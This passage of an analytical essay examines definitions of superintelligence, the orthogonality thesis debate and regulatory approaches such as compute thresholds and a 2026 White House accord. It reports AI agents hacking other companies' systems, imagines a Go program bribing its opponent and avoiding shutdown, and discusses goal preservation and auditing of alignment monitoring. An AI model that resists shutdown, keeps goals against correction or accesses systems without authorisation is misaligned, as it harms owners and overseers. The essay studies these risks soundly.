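Other sceptics argue from fundamental limits. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, says that small errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless, and that more computing power doesn't help. He concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

The weather is a good example. Suppose errors in the measurements double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown 100-fold. The forecast then lasts about 13 days. With measurements 1,000 times more precise, it lasts about 33 days. Forecasting a year ahead would require measurements about 10⁵³ times more precise, which nobody will ever manage. So chaos rules out a machine that always knows what the weather will be, but not one whose forecasts last more than twice as long as ours.

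Sotala replies to Lawrence that even if prediction has a limit, people may be far from it. He adds that a planner doesn't need to foresee everything, because it can respond to events as they happen. A chess master can't work out the whole game before the first move, but she still beats a novice by handling each new position better.

Limits on computation work the same way. A driver who has to visit 50 towns and return to the first can choose from about 3 × 10⁶² routes, and nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest one quickly. But a method from the 1970s quickly finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, as long as detours never shorten a trip. Genewein and colleagues note that many of these limits apply to the worst cases, and that approximate answers are often good enough. If the definition requires the best route every time, computational hardness may well make superintelligence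 impossible in practice. If it only requires better routes than people find, hardness is much less of an obstacle, because people face it too.

Incomputability, which stops anyone from building AIXI, is a limit of the same kind. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but no human is known who can either. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a related result, Gödel's theorem, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. For this to count against superintelligence, he would have to show that people escape the limit and that no artificial system could escape it in the same way.

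The need for experiments is a more practical constraint. A better scientist can learn more from old data but still has to wait for some new results. How much this delay matters depends on the field, as it did in Luuk's simulation, and human scientists face it too.

Genewein and colleagues list all these limits in one table, along with physical ones such as the speed of light and the energy that computing requires. They say it is hard to work out from the table whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The limits are enough to rule out a superintelligence by Tom's definition, which requires it to always get the best result. They don't count against Ruth's poker machine, because it only has to play better than everyone else.

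### Limits close to the human level

The sceptics' best answer is that, in the tasks that matter most, the best possible performance may be only slightly better than human performance. Nobody can play noughts and crosses much better than a competent adult, and politics may be more like noughts and crosses than chess. Tetlock studied experts' long-term political forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have predicted how.

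If they are right, a machine with a thousand times our working memory would gain almost nothing at this task. A defender of Bostrom's definition could say that "virtually all domains" allows a few such exceptions. But a sceptic could reply that an exception for long-term politics leaves out much of what a machine would need to run the world.

Lack of feedback could have a similar effect. Sotala cites a review that rated weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants as good at their jobs, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts as poor at theirs. The first group usually find out soon whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. A machine doing the analyst's job would often get no more feedback. Sotala thinks the machine could learn a lot about people from the huge number of online conversations, but admits that it needs outside data to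 check its model of human behaviour.

Some evidence points the other way. On questions that were usually about the next few months, superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, so a task can look impossible only because nobody has the right tools yet. Even if nobody can predict a shock such as the September 11 attacks, Tetlock argues that good forecasters can predict much of what follows.

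The sceptics' answer therefore has to be tested one task at a time. In chess, people turned out to play far below the best possible level. In political forecasting a year ahead, the superforecasters show that most people have some room to improve, but nobody knows how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be. For forecasts twenty years ahead, there may be hardly any room to improve.

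### Supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) is an April Fools' joke in the form of an academic paper. It gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that talk of supersized machines is meaningless because nobody has defined "human-level largeness". The term might mean height, weight, volume or something more complicated, and any machine could be larger than a human on some of these measures and smaller on others.

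The vagueness of the word "intelligence" doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible. "Larger than a human" is also vague when we compare a tall, thin machine with a short, heavy man, but a container ship is larger by any sensible measure. Similarly, a machine that was better than everyone at every mental task would be more intelligent than us however we weighted the tasks.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* calls the parody "pretty accurate" as a picture of the arguments its author had seen that AI can't exist or wouldn't be dangerous. The comparison is unfair to the more serious sceptics. Readers know the parody's conclusion is false before they look at the arguments, because everyone has seen a container ship, but nobody has a superintelligence to point to. Measures of size also tend to go together, while a machine can be superb at mathematics and poor at persuasion. Chalmers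 himself says that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

Thorstad accepts the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument and objects to the predicted growth, so his argument doesn't depend on the idea being vague. He asks for a clearer definition only when someone wants to say that machines have become millions of times more intelligent. That request is reasonable, because it isn't clear what a person a thousand times more intelligent than average would be able to do, whereas a person a thousand times taller than average would be about 1.7 kilometres tall.

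Chalmers restates his argument without the word "intelligence". He needs one ability, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems that are even better at it, and a second ability that people care about and that improves along with the first. Each candidate for the second ability has to be considered separately, and he thinks the case is stronger for doing science than for being happy.

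## Defining the term for a safety argument or a rule

Suppose a company sells a "superintelligent" financial adviser under a contract that defines a superintelligence as a system that achieves the best outcome for you. The company can then truthfully promise that no superintelligence will ever cheat you, but this promise doesn't protect your money. If the system empties your account, it hasn't achieved the best outcome for you, so by that definition it was never a superintelligence.

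The contract's definition includes alignment, so "unaligned superintelligence" becomes a contradiction in terms, but this doesn't make any machine safer. Suppose engineers could build ten machines, all far better than people at science, persuasion and hacking, and three of them would act against their owners. Under a capability definition, all ten are superintelligences and 30% of them are misaligned. Under the contract's definition, at most seven are superintelligences and none of those is misaligned, but the three that would act against their owners are just as dangerous.

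This definition could do harm in a law. If a government required a licence to build a superintelligence and defined the word this way, developers could build the three dangerous machines without one.

### Whether beating people at everything includes ethics

Good conduct can also enter a definition less openly. Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds people in "virtually all domains of interest", and ethics is presumably one of those domains. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this to criticise the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They give the argument two premises:

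1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first is about *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

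They then try using one meaning throughout. If intelligence means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, and a machine that greatly exceeds people should be able to do this too. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful. Chess programs are already superhuman, but they have no information about the world beyond the board, so they don't threaten anyone.

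Such a program would have to look beyond its task to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that works out it can win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a machine capable of these thoughts couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider the idea without acting on it. He accepts that it would be able to reason about ethics better than people. But if "better" means "better for winning at Go", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is false, and an intelligent machine will avoid believing it. If "better" refers to an outside standard,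 such as the Ten Commandments, the machine can work out that killing everyone violates the standard and still not care.

He also explains why a machine would usually keep its goal. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce. If keeping its goal would produce a billion paperclips and switching would produce a thousand, it keeps its goal. It might switch if a more powerful machine offered it enough paperclips to do so, but it would still be switching to get more paperclips.

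Bostrom's definition is about "cognitive performance", so a machine could meet it by reasoning about honesty better than people do. Also requiring the machine to *be* more honest than people would put good conduct back into the definition.

Some philosophers, including Kant, have held that anyone who really knows what is right will be motivated to do it. Häggström says this would make a superintelligence behave morally only if three disputed claims were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them.

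Even a machine that followed the true morality might not keep us safe. If that morality were to maximise pleasure, the machine might convert human brains into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström's reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors also depends partly on the definition of "goal". Lindenfors had asked him why the paperclip machine couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, maximising paperclips was never really its goal. This answer rules out any counterexample to his claim, and he later conceded that it was a bit circular. The definition can't settle whether real machines will have such fixed goals, because that depends on how they work.

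Häggström treats what remains as a matter of probability. If there is a 25% chance that all three moral claims are true and would prevent a catastrophe, and a 20% chance of catastrophe otherwise, the overall risk is 15%. Müller and Cannon wouldn't necessarily object to this kind of calculation, since they say they could be wrong and that the high stakes make the risk worth investigating.

### The orthogonality thesis

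The second premise is based on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* as "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis means that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. There are exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

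Bostrom uses "intelligence" here to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than his 1998 definition of superintelligence, which included general wisdom. He illustrates the narrower sense with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild discomfort on any other day. Even if this preference is irrational, he could be extremely good at arranging his life to satisfy it, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

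Part of the conclusion follows from this definition. With the definition substituted in, the thesis is roughly that nearly any level of skill at achieving goals can go with nearly any goal. That is hard to deny, because the definition already leaves out skill at choosing goals. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He says the thesis could still be true, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it needs to understand those facts.

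Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says only that we can't infer that a machine has good goals from the fact that it is intelligent. It doesn't make superintelligence dangerous by definition, which is what happens if intelligence is defined as getting your way. Bostrom also has a good reason for using the narrower sense of intelligence, because he wants to predict what machines would do. A machine that plans brilliantly could have a huge effect on the world whether or not philosophers would call it fully rational.

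Anyone arguing that superintelligence is dangerous still has to explain how a machine with this kind of intelligence could threaten people. Müller and Cannon are right that a chess program doesn't, but that is largely because it represents nothing except the board. A detailed model of the world would let it consider plans that involve bribery or power supplies, without making it question its goal. The argument can therefore use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises, if it means superhuman skill at predicting and planning about the world in general. The first premise then needs evidence that people could build such a machine and would be unable to control it.

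The argument also needs evidence about which goals machines are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that almost all combinations of high intelligence and motivation are possible from the claim that they are all about equally likely. Similarly, parents could give their baby almost any name, but they are much more likely to choose Emma than Teapot.

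Bostrom's thesis is only the first claim. He makes a separate engineering claim that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The thesis doesn't establish this second claim.

### Definitions that must apply before the harm

A regulator needs a definition that somebody can apply in time to prevent harm. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

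This capability definition compares the system with humans, and it works well enough for a public appeal because most readers will understand what the signatories fear. It would be harder to enforce as a law. A ban on *development* has to apply before the machine exists, when nobody can test it, so an inspector would have to predict that a training run will produce something that outperforms everyone. If the inspector waits for test results, a positive result means the developer has already built what the ban was meant to prevent.

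A developer could also exploit the word "essentially" by leaving the machine weak at a few tasks and adding those abilities later. To prevent this, legislators could set the threshold well below superintelligence or include systems that a developer could easily upgrade to reach it.

### A contract with a price on the definition

Contracts face the same problem, and the parties often stand to gain or lose money depending on the definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses leaked documents that reportedly required ChatGPT to generate $100 billion in profit before OpenAI could declare that it had achieved AGI. The definition mattered to Microsoft because the agreement under which it had invested in OpenAI gave it no right to benefit from AGI.

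The test is an outcome definition that accountants can apply, unlike "significantly outperform all humans". But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A modest chatbot with 500 million subscribers, each bringing in $5 of profit a month, would pass in three years and four months, while a far more capable system would fail if it never left the laboratory.

A company can also manipulate the test by cutting prices or spending more on research to lower its profit. Fletcher and Khan point out that it is also unclear what it would mean for the AI itself to "generate" the profit. If all of a product's income and costs count, they say, the test just gives Microsoft a period of time in which to benefit from OpenAI's work. They suggest this might be about ten years, based on estimates of revenue from Microsoft's Copilot.

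A profit target may have been good enough for the contract. Two companies dividing future income don't need to know what intelligence is, and the target gives an investor time to earn its money back. But it would be useless for protecting the public, because a dangerous system could appear long before the profit does.

The partnership's later terms require independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. This makes the decision less dependent on sales, but the experts still need a standard. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves the experts to decide which humans and how much work counts as "most". Fletcher and Khan think that a threshold like this may reward companies for postponing a declaration, being vague about what their systems can do, or letting the definition drift. Elon Musk had the opposite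 incentive when he claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

### A government changes the word

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, explains that for now the new term has the meaning an existing statute gives "artificial intelligence". A January 2025 order took its definition of AI from the same statute, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* shows.

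The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. A spam filter does this, so it counts as a super intelligence under the order.

This is a stipulative definition, which Trump was free to make for the executive branch, but it shows why Hitchcock warns against exploiting a word's older associations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had inaugurated "The Era of Super Intelligence". Under his definition, that era began decades ago, because the term covers systems such as spam filters. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump defended the new name by calling the technology "extreme intelligence", but the definition doesn't require any particular level of intelligence.

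The order has little immediate legal effect. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* points out that agencies will write "super intelligence" in their own documents while the laws they administer still say "artificial intelligence". The order could matter more later, because it instructs the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of super intelligence within 60 days and to assess whether that definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI.

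Only Congress could adopt the new definition. If it defined superintelligence as a system that outperforms every human, and replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in every statute, laws that now apply to ordinary hiring software or face recognition would stop covering them.

Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and that a binding rule could be challenged on free speech grounds. If companies had to use the term, an investor who read that a firm "relies on super intelligence" could not tell from the phrase whether the firm used a highly advanced system or a simple spam filter.

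### The White House Accord

On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page agreement. Arnold & Porter's detailed account of it includes no definition of super intelligence. The commitments can apply without one because they are meant for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". "Frontier" usually means among the most capable at the time, so it compares models with other models rather than with people.

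The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess the controls and the monitoring, and an independent committee of the company's board will oversee everything.

The main advantage of this approach is that checks begin during training, so nobody has to wait until a model is superintelligent or agree on whether it is. A relative term like "frontier" also keeps up with progress, but it stops covering a model once better ones appear, even if that model is just as dangerous as before.

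The companies keep a lot of control over how the checks work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore look for a lenient auditor or an easy test. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A model that manipulated customers into spending more would be operating as intended if the company wanted it to do that.

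The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Arnold & Porter note that a company could face legal action for deceptive practices if it breaks a public commitment. They add that courts and insurers may come to treat voluntary standards like these as normal practice, even for companies that didn't sign.

### Training compute as a proxy

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so some legislators use a *proxy*, something easier to measure that tends to correlate with what they care about. They usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

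A developer can estimate this number before training starts. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. An inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran, without needing a theory of intelligence.

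However, compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a developer would need only about 3 × 10²³ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁵ today. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which can transfer much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

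Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements made after training. A different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. High training compute doesn't guarantee capability either, since a developer could waste 10²⁶ operations on a badly designed model that does nothing well.

These failures matter less if crossing the threshold only triggers further tests. A threshold that sometimes flags harmless models is still useful, as long as regulators test a flagged model before restricting it. Missing a model that is dangerous in a new way is more serious, so regulators need to be able to test models below the threshold as well.

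### The case for outcome terms

A rule could address outcomes without mentioning intelligence. The public mostly cares whether an AI system steals money or helps someone make a weapon, not how it scores on a test. People can also often check outcomes without agreeing on what intelligence is.

One commitment in the accord already works this way. The companies agreed to have controls that stop their models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. If a model breaks into another company's server, the break-in may appear in the server's records, however capable the model is.

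Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. A rule against unauthorised access would cover these incidents, but a rule that applied only to machines better than all humans at everything might not.

An outcome term in a rule should name a specific result, such as unauthorised access. "The best outcome" is useless here because an inspector could not tell whether a system had achieved it without knowing how every alternative would have turned out.

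The main weakness of outcome rules is that they can come too late. If the harm includes human extinction, no one will be left to enforce them. Making companies pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. If it expects to make $2 billion, the project looks profitable.

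For harms like these, regulators have to act on what a system could do, so they need capability tests despite the problems with them. Aviation regulators use both kinds of evidence. They investigate every serious crash, and they make manufacturers test a new aircraft before it carries passengers.
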